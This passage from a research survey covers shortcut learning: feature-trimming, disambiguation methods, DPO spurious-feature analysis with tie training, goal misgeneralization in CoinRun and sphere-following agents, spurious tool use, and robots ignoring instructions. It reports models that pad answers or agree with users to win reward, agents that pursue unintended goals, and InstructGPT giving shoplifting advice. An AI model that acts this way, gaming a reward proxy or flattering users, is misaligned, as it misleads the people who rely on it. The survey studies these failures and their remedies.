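People can also judge features after training. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for language models in which a person inspects the features the model computes and deletes those that look irrelevant to the task.

Individual units in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to judge. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite the model's internal activations as a sum:

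activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present in the current text. Most f values are zero. The term b is the same for every text. A person can often work out what a direction represents by reading the passages where its f is highest.

The experiment used short professional biographies. In training, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and estimated how much its accuracy depended on each direction. They found 67 that mattered, inspected them, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They set those 55 to zero. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses,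 so if a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about half the time.

| Classifier | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 directions removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining used the same male professors and female nurses as before, yet the reliance on gender did not return. For comparison, the researchers used gender labels to find the 55 directions that contributed most to predicting gender and removed those instead. Overall accuracy was the same, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. They also tried to repeat the procedure with individual units but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

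This is the most direct of these methods, because a person judges the features rather than the examples, and the method doesn't need labelled examples that break the correlation. But the evidence comes from one small model and one pair of professions. In principle the person doesn't need to know the unintended feature beforehand, but these researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew what they might find. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations in an error term that nobody can inspect.

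### Asking which rule is meant

A single labelled photograph of a cow in an unusual place can eliminate many of the rules that fit the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method for choosing which photograph to label. DivDis needs unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the model.

In one example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. The network has two final layers, called heads, and both learn to label these images correctly. The network also trains on unlabelled images, some of which show cows on sand. On these, training penalises the mutual information between the heads, which is how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. One head may then learn to use the animal and the other the background. A further term keeps each head's mix of labels realistic, because a head that labelled every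 image "cow" would also avoid the penalty.

Rewarding disagreement between the two heads directly would be simpler, but a head that always predicted the opposite of the other would disagree completely while using the same feature.

DivDis then ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' answers differ. Someone labels the top few, and the designer keeps the head that got more of them right. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could instead compare heat maps of what each head uses. Labels seem safer, because heat maps can highlight a tag that a model does not rely on.

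In a version of Waterbirds where every training image had the usual background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group, while two networks trained separately, with the same selection step, reached 36.0%. On tumour images from a hospital not represented in the labelled data, DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best competing method. It did poorly on the standard CelebA task when both it and Just Train Twice could use group labels to choose their settings, with 55.0% in the worst group against 81.1% for Just Train Twice. Without those labels, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

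The penalty is based on the assumption that the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled images. If cows and camels are equally common on grass and sand, a head that follows the animal and a head that follows the background incur no penalty. If only a tenth of the images show an unusual pairing, the same two heads agree 90% of the time, and training pushes them away from the right answer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that DivDis worked best when the two features were unrelated in the unlabelled data. D-BAT, a rival method that does reward disagreement, worked best when every pairing was reversed. Moving away from a method's best mix lowered its accuracy by up to 30 points.

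Benoit and colleagues also found that switching from the best network design or pretraining to the second best could lower performance by up to 20 points. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. That is discouraging, because real data usually fit far more than two rules, and a person can choose only among the rules the heads have learned.

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI approach the same problem under the name concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. The group's algorithm, ACE, also trains several heads that fit the labelled data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the user sets a minimum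 share of unlabelled examples on which the heads should disagree. Training selects that share from the examples where the heads already disagree most, and increases their disagreement only on those.

With the minimum set to 50%, ACE reached 70.9% accuracy in the worst group on the standard Waterbirds data, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. With the minimum set to 10%, ACE reached only 53.9%, so this setting mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis. Daniels and colleagues propose raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data jumps, but they used the true answers to decide what counted as a jump. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the training labels.

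The approach can be applied to goals as well as labels. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random places. ACE compared the old levels with unlabelled pictures from 50 new ones and produced two candidate reward functions. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each, and the agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward.

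| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7% |

The paper reports this as a more than fourfold improvement because it first subtracts the 55.5% that an agent gets by running right. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of the gain may come from practice on the new levels, which the ordinary agent did not have.

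All of these methods need unlabelled data in which the features don't always occur together. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, 2025) replaces this data with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. At certain stages of training, the generator can produce images with new combinations of features, even if those features were correlated in its training images. This worked about as well as methods that collect extra data. Generated images can show that two rules differ, but a person still has to say which rule is right.

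### When a model learns to ignore the wrong things

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore a general class of input changes. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within a set limit, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network must learn to give the original label anyway. This might reduce reliance on unintended features, which researchers have often blamed for networks' sensitivity to tiny changes.

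Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the opposite for backgrounds. Across five benchmarks, adversarially trained networks generally relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. The twenty adversarially trained networks they tested covered two network sizes, two ways of measuring the size of a change to an image, and five limits on that size.

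A model that predicts with a weighted sum of features shows why. If an attacker can change the input by a total length of ε, the worst change adds ε × ‖θ‖ to the error, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights. Suppose an unintended feature nearly duplicates the intended one. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the intended feature alone, the attacker can add ε to the error. If it puts 0.5 on each, the attacker can add only ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71ε, because the change has to be split between the two features.

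If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε at once, the added error is ε times the sum of the weights, which is the same in both cases. The unintended feature then helps only if its values are larger. If they are three times as large, it needs a third of the weight, so the attacker can add only a third as much error. Moayeri and colleagues found a weaker effect in networks trained against this kind of attack, except on the Salient ImageNet images.

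The networks' accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell in proportion to their lower accuracy on ordinary images. It fell further on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, so the unusual backgrounds may not explain all of the extra drop.

A network can also become insensitive to changes that should alter its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) showed that an image's content can change to another class while the network's output stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) connected this problem to adversarial training. They made small edits that changed an image's class according to human labellers, such as adding a short stroke that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. Networks trained to resist edits of that size kept their old answer, because they had learned to ignore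 small changes even when those changes altered the correct class.

Calling a cue spurious can also mislead designers about its effect. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2023) sorts the images in a class by how strongly a supposedly spurious cue appears in them, and found classes where the cue's presence lowers accuracy. A cue shared between classes could cause this, since a mountain behind a marmot is also evidence for "volcano". In such a class, a designer who assumed the cue helped and gave extra weight to the images without it would be emphasising the easier images.

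### Comparing the methods

Published comparisons do not identify a best method. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that rankings of methods differ substantially between benchmarks, and a method that leads on one can do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to rely on the benchmark that most resembles their own problem.

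The results above show some of this disagreement. DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CivilComments, Spread Spurious Attribute on CelebA, and group DRO on MultiNLI. Most of those gaps are only a few points, too small to mean much when the two Waterbirds figures for group DRO, 86.0% and 91.4%, differ by more than five. DivDis's drop from 81.0% on Waterbirds (when tuned without group labels) to 55.0% on CelebA is harder to dismiss.

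Broader tests can hide failures completely. Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on out-of-distribution benchmarks, and many researchers have concluded from this that harmful reliance on unintended features is rare in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from pooling different kinds of examples into one score.

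A benchmark also scores a method only on features that its builders recorded. The table lists what a person supplies for each method and which unintended features the method does not address.

| Method | What the person supplies | Unintended features left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Any feature not used to define the groups, such as shared words when the groups record only negation |
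| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | A small set of examples balanced across groups | Any feature that still predicts the label in the balanced set |
| Core risk minimisation | Judgments about which features are part of the object | Anything inside the marked area, such as texture |
| SHIFT | A judgment on each direction that affects the answer | Signals in the autoencoders' error term, and directions that the person misreads |
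| DivDis and ACE | Unlabelled examples from the new setting, and a few labels or one choice | Any feature that still goes with the intended one in the unlabelled examples |
| Adversarial training | The size and type of change to ignore | Anything that takes a larger change to alter, such as the whole background |

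## Unintended features in preference training of language models

Group labels and marked images help when each input has one right answer, such as "waterbird". A request to explain a tax form has many acceptable answers, so developers of language models often collect comparisons instead. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training on these comparisons is called preference training, and it usually takes one of two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

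### How comparisons reward length and agreement

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred when both answers have equal scores, and a 73% chance when its score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the annotators' choices as closely as possible, but the data don't include the annotators' reasons. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs because careful answers tend to be longer. A reward model that measured only length could rank 70% of the pairs correctly, and would fit them best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher.

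Preference training can reward lists, headings and a formal tone in the same way. It can also reward agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts support. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) found that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with answer length, and less strongly with tone and agreement with the user.

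Unlike a cow detector's images, the answers scored in preference training come from a language model that learns to write whatever scores highly. The model can add length without adding content, so length may stop predicting quality in its answers even if it did in the annotators' pairs.

### Preference training as a regression

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse which features DPO teaches a model to use. They describe each answer by a list of "causal" features, which determine how good the answer is, and "spurious" features, which only correlate with people's choices in the training data. Their invariance assumption is that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed doesn't change people's preferences. In the example below, quality is the only causal feature and length is the only spurious one.

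The argument has four steps.

1. Assume that the model's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Training can change the weights but not the features.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. This gives a quality gap Δq and a length gap Δl for each pair.
3. DPO then minimises the average of −log σ(β(w_q Δq + w_l Δl)). The weights w_q and w_l are measured from the starting model's weights, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near that starting point. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to feature gaps.
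4. Assume that the margin, which is the quantity inside σ, is small. The curve σ(z) is then close to the straight line 1/2 + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2.

With the straight line in place of the curve, training settles where two equations hold:

S_qq w_q + S_ql w_l = (2/β) m_q

S_ql w_q + S_ll w_l = (2/β) m_l

Here m_q and m_l are the average gaps, S_qq and S_ll are the averages of the squared gaps, and S_ql is the average product of the two gaps. The equations don't include the number of training pairs because they assume unlimited data.

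### Two sources of weight on length

The table shows the weights when 2/β and both average squares are 1, the average quality gap is 0.5, and the other two quantities vary.

| Average length gap (m_l) | Cross term (S_ql) | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first row is an example of what Moya and colleagues call mean bias. Chosen answers are longer on average, so length gains weight even though its cross term with quality is zero. This begins with the first training step, which changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's average gap between chosen and rejected answers.

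The second row shows correlation leakage. Chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average, but length and quality tend to rise together. A model that rewards quality alone would therefore favour longer answers more than the data support, and a negative weight on length corrects for this. Penalising length is also a form of reliance on it. The third row has both effects, and quality and length each get a weight of 0.3125.

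The weight on length is zero in the fourth row, where the two effects cancel. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is nonzero in all but a vanishingly small share of possible cases. But the average length gap in this row, 0.3, is 0.6 × 0.5, the value that would arise if annotators judged only by quality and the length gap were, on average, proportional to the quality gap. So in one very natural case, with unlimited data, this linear model would put no weight on length. For the gap to be 0.5, either annotators have to reward length itself to some degree, which the invariance assumption rules out, or quality and length have to be related in a less simple way.

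It is unclear from the simulations how much this matters. In the paper's basic linear dataset, the artificial annotators respond to all features, including spurious ones. In another experiment they respond only to the causal features, and accuracy on data with the correlation reversed still levels off just below chance. However, that experiment also caps the overall size of the weights, and a cap can by itself favour spreading weight over correlated features. The theorem is most convincing for data whose annotators slightly favour length, which is probably true of much real data.

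A weight on length does no harm while the length gap between better and worse answers stays the same. In the third row, quality and length each contribute 0.3125 × 0.5 = 0.156 to the better answer's average lead, before multiplying by β. If better answers are shorter by 0.5 when people use the model, the two contributions cancel and the average lead is zero. Moya and colleagues split the model's total shortfall in the new setting into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks as developers collect more pairs. The other comes from the change in setting, and more pairs of the original kind do not reduce it.

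The numbers in the third row are approximate because the typical margin there is about 1.1, near the limit of the range where the straight line fits well.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of answers with equal quality but different lengths. They choose the preferred answer in each pair by coin flip and leave the training objective unchanged.

Suppose ties make up a quarter of the data, with an average squared length gap of 1. They add nothing to the average gaps or to the cross term, because quality does not differ within a tie and the coin flips cancel out. The equations for the mixture are:

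0.75 w_q + 0.45 w_l = 0.375

0.45 w_q + 1.00 w_l = 0.375

The weight on length falls from 0.31 to about 0.21, and the weight on quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.38. Both trends continue as the share of ties increases.

| Share of ties | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Ties reduce the weight on length more when the tied responses differ more in length. If the average squared length gap in the ties is 5 instead of 1, a 25% share of ties brings the weight down to 0.09.

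Random labels have this effect because a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it. If the model gives the longer answer a margin of 1, its loss is 0.31 when the random label matches that preference and 1.31 when it does not, for an average of 0.81. With a margin of zero, the loss is always 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model to score the two answers equally, and because they are already equal in quality, it can do so only by reducing the weight on length. The general proof also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the forces pushing weight onto the spurious features.

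Developers who know that length is the problem could instead collect pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Each such pair reduces the model's preference for length more than a tie does, but too many of them would teach the model to penalise length, whereas ties stop changing the model once it scores both answers equally. Ties can also reduce reliance on features that nobody has identified, if some of the tied answers happen to differ in them.

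### Experiments with networks and hotels

The assumption of fixed features does not hold for neural networks, so Moya and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears there. They used a random nonlinear function to mix the causal and spurious features, then trained a small network on the result. When they reversed the correlation in the test data, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on the reversed test reached about 70% with the larger training sets but changed little with the smallest ones.

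They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. A formula based on features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, including the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, did not affect a hotel's value but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. The "informative" ties paired hotels of nearly equal value whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible. For comparison, they trained another model on ties whose irrelevant details differed less.

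| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties had more training data in total, but the two kinds of tie came in equal amounts, so the ten-point difference on the reversed test must come from the contrast. Oddly, accuracy was higher with a reversed correlation than with none, which should not happen if informative ties only shrank the weight on the irrelevant details. The ties may have pushed that weight slightly past zero, or the reversed test may have been easier.

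A planted feature can do less damage than this, depending on the task and the training objective. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in training data, such as a date that appeared in correct answers and never in incorrect ones. They varied the share of examples with the pattern from 10% to 90% and evaluated 162 trained models. Accuracy often fell as the share grew, but in some settings it barely changed or even rose. In arithmetic, preference methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. They did worse on several tasks that required answering questions about a document, scoring roughly 0.30 to 0.34 against 0.40 to 0.48.

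### Choosing which ties to use

Training on two answers as a tie changes nothing if the model already gives them the same score, and changes little if the scores are close. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie's pull on the weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the current model's margin between the two answers. This factor is about 0.10 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.76 for a margin of 2.

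The size of the pull alone does not predict a tie's effect, because the other weights also adjust and a tie can even increase reliance. Calculating the full effect for a language model takes a lot of computation. But under simplifying assumptions about how the ties vary, someone who can see only the margins does best by picking the ties with the largest margins.

The researchers tested this on a version of the hotel task and on an emoji task. In the emoji task, the safe answer was always preferred. It usually had more emojis than the unsafe answer in training and fewer in the test. The table shows accuracy on the reversed test after adding 500 ties.

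| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

In the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. But in both tasks, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and could produce ties automatically by swapping in another hotel's details or deleting the emojis. *Selective Tie Learning* does not show how to build reliable ties for ordinary requests or how many to use.

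### Who decides that two answers are equally good

With real answers, a person or another model has to judge whether two are equally good. That judgement brings both the designer's intention and the judge's mistakes into training.

Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is its quality plus half its length, both measured on the same scale. When this judge calls two answers equal and one is longer by 1, the longer answer is really worse by 0.5. Training on the tie pushes the model to score them equally:

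w_l × 1 − w_q × 0.5 = 0, so w_l = 0.5 w_q

These ties are supposed to remove the model's reliance on length, but they pull the weight on length towards half the weight on quality instead of towards zero. They would still reduce the reliance in the worked example, where the two weights started out equal, but would increase it in a model whose weight on length was already below half its weight on quality.

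Tie training can therefore correct a quick judge's errors only to the extent that a more careful judge can detect them. A developer could have ordinary annotators label most of the pairs and ask specialists, with more time and access to sources, to identify the ties. The model would then rely less on features that sway the annotators but not the specialists. If a confident tone sways both groups, the specialists will tend to rate a confident answer as equal to a slightly better cautious one, and training on those ties will preserve some of the model's reliance on confidence.

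Moya and colleagues suggest that developers who do not know which feature is causing the problem could list likely ones, such as verbosity or formatting, and rewrite answers to vary those features without changing the content. Someone still has to check that the content is the same.

### Penalising a list of features

Ye and colleagues instead ask for a list of features that the reward model should not use. Their method, PRISM, measures the listed features in each answer, using character count for length, the share of distinct words for vocabulary, and GPT-4o ratings from 0 to 10 for features such as tone and agreement. Training then requires a slightly larger score gap than usual between two answers whose listed features are similar, which should push the model to find other differences between them. It also penalises correlation between the scores and each listed feature.

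On RewardBench, a test of reward models, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training of the same base model and 87.0% for the best alternative. On RM-Bench, which includes differences in style that can mislead a reward model, PRISM had the highest average, 71.0%, and the next highest was 70.1%. However, it got only 46.9% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing, while another model got 53.0%. The scores PRISM assigned to responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or agreement.

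Forcing the correlation between reward and length to zero can make a reward model worse, as with genre and the film-review classifier. Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 across answers. A reward model that used only quality would produce scores that also correlate with length at 0.6. To bring this to zero, a model with a weight of 0.5 on quality would need a weight of −0.3 on length, so it would score answers lower for being long.

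The list is also debatable. Besides length and agreement, it includes creativity and helpfulness, and GPT-4o rates helpfulness by how helpful and informative the answer is. Helpfulness is one of the main things developers want preference training to increase. Ye and colleagues may have meant only the appearance of helpfulness, but the rating does not separate that from actual helpfulness. The penalties are small, so their effect on the scores may be too, but the example shows how easily an intended feature can end up on such a list.

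### When length or tone is part of quality

Moya and colleagues illustrate a tie with a short hotel recommendation that praises the service and location and a longer one that adds a detailed list of amenities. They treat the two as equally good, differing only in length. But a traveller who needs parking would prefer the longer one, and amenities contribute to a hotel's value in their hotel experiment.

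Length is often a by-product of something developers want, such as completeness. For example, a proof with a missing step is shorter and worse than a complete one. Developers can help separate length from completeness by editing answers in two ways. Adding repetition makes an answer longer but no more useful, so the padded version should be labeled as tied with the original or worse. Removing a necessary step makes an answer shorter and worse, so the original should be labeled as better. Training a model on both kinds of pair encourages it to reward completeness without encouraging it to reward padding.

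Length is sometimes an intended feature. If a user asks for exactly two sentences, a five-sentence answer is wrong even if its content is good. Tone can also be an intended feature, since a joke that improves a birthday message would ruin a letter of condolence. Hedging is sometimes an empty habit, but it can also show how uncertain the evidence is.

An assistant should agree with a user only when the user is right. PRISM's rating puts agreement and flattery on a single scale, so it can give the same score to an assistant that confirms a correct calculation and one that confirms a wrong calculation. A better test asks the same question while changing only the opinion the user expresses, since this should not change the assistant's assessment of the facts.

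Ties can reflect these differences because someone judges each one against a particular request. They might judge a short and a long answer to be tied when the request is for the name of a capital city, but prefer one of them when the request is for a proof. A penalty on the overall correlation between score and length treats the two requests alike.

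## Agents that learn an unintended goal

A reward model that favours length gives some answers the wrong score, but when a model controls a game character or a robot, relying on the wrong feature can affect a long series of actions. Such a model, called an agent, may head towards the feature or follow it. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions) to collect more reward.

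### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the video game in which Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE. The character starts at the far left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting the coin. Software generates the levels, so developers can test an agent on levels it has never seen.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first showed that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level generally ignore it when it is placed elsewhere. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, one agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022),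 in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible. It had apparently been collecting coins only by running into them.

In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

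Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, even though the incentive to do so was tiny. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, an agent that ignored the coin still hit it in 55.5% of levels. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin during training would miss only about 0.9% of all the coins (2% × 44.5%). Agents in mazes needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

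*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if situations where two goals call for different behaviour are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can be close to optimal by the usual standard of average reward. The paper instead recommends minimising the agent's largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any situation. It proves that this approach, which resembles worst-group training, protects against the problem.

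### Following the wrong partner

In Shah and colleagues' main example, an agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

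The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though it could observe the rewards it was losing. The researchers wanted the agent to notice the first penalty, stop following, and look for the right order itself. But the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had little chance to learn that a penalty could mean the partner was wrong.

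When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. This capability failure did less harm than competently following a bad partner.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) reports that this example arose in earlier work on agents that learn from others, rather than by design. This makes it better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise by accident. However, the agent was also trained on a separate objective, to predict its partner's position. Nothing rewarded the agent for following its partner, but this objective may have made the partner an especially easy feature to use.

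### How this differs from a faulty reward

Designers can also get unwanted behaviour by rewarding the wrong thing, which researchers call specification gaming. Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward can distinguish the two problems. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a language model that learns to pad its answers scores well, so the reward is at fault. The sphere agent gets a negative score, so its reward was right but it learned a different goal. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in cases like this as underspecified rather than incorrect, meaning that more than one goal fits it.

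In another of their games, an agent learned an unintended goal even though its rewards distinguished that goal from the intended one. The agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, and the agent learned to favour shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

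In real systems, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned an unintended goal from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on people's preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful requests, so "be informative" fitted the feedback just as well as "be informative unless the request is harmful". But the people who compared answers for its training were told to put helpfulness first. If they preferred answers like this one, the feedback was wrong, and the model's output alone cannot show which explanation is right.

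### A cue that triggers a web search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied a similar problem in a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. The reward depended only on the final answer.

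In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The cue was an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, a label that looked like a web index entry, or the word "REFERENCE" in brackets. They then tested the model on mathematics problems, each with and without the cue. The table shows how often the model searched when given problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used in training.

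| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

A model trained without cues searched at most 3.9% of the time, even when the test problems contained a cue. The problem would barely have shown up in accuracy, the usual measure of success. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web index label and 84.4% without it, although the model searched more than 40 times as often with the label.

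Adding programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems did not have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues think a model comes to rely on a cue only if it is learning to use the tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues added to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two tools, with one training run per condition.

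The effect also depended on what share of the training examples with the cue were search questions. With the answer tags, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all of them were and 11.7 points when 80% were, and it disappeared at 70%. The exact threshold is uncertain because each setting was run only once.

This case falls between goal misgeneralization and a faulty reward. The designers wanted the model to avoid unnecessary searches, but an unnecessary search that still led to the right answer earned full reward. To fix this, they used a second language model to judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one that was not. The search rate on the mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue.

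### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Robots that take spoken or written instructions often use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so the unintended feature comes from the demonstrations rather than from a reward.

Ordinary tests can fail to reveal that a robot ignores its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, while the same kind of model trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. The test therefore hardly required language, though the second model may still have used it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Several models kept high scores on a standard benchmark without the instructions, and tended to perform a familiar task when given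 a different instruction.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether a real robot followed its instructions or cues in the scene. The robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. In the demonstrations, the purple cup always went left and had a blue towel behind it, while the green cup always went right and had no towel. In the crossed trials, the researchers swapped these pairings, for example by asking the robot to put the green cup on the left. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that the scene suggests. Because a robot can also fail without attempting that task, the test separates following the wrong cue from incompetence.

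The remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the model's image features. The classifier learns to predict the task more accurately, while the model's image-processing part learns to make the prediction harder. The image features that reveal the task therefore keep changing, which makes the instruction a more reliable signal. The table compares ordinary training with task scrubbing on crossed trials. In the simulated tasks, the misleading cue was the camera's viewpoint.

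| Model and setting | Success, ordinary | Success, scrubbed | Shortcut rate, ordinary | Shortcut rate, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-V1, real robot | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, real robot | 47.5% | 92.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
| π0, simulated | 0% | 48% | 99% | 0% |
| π0.5, simulated | 0% | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| SmolVLA, simulated | 10% | 73% | 0% | 0% |

The two SmolVLA models learned from the same demonstrations but have different pretrained vision-language components, so the data alone did not determine how strongly a model relied on the cue. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, and the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. Its success on ordinary trials also fell from 66% to 45%.

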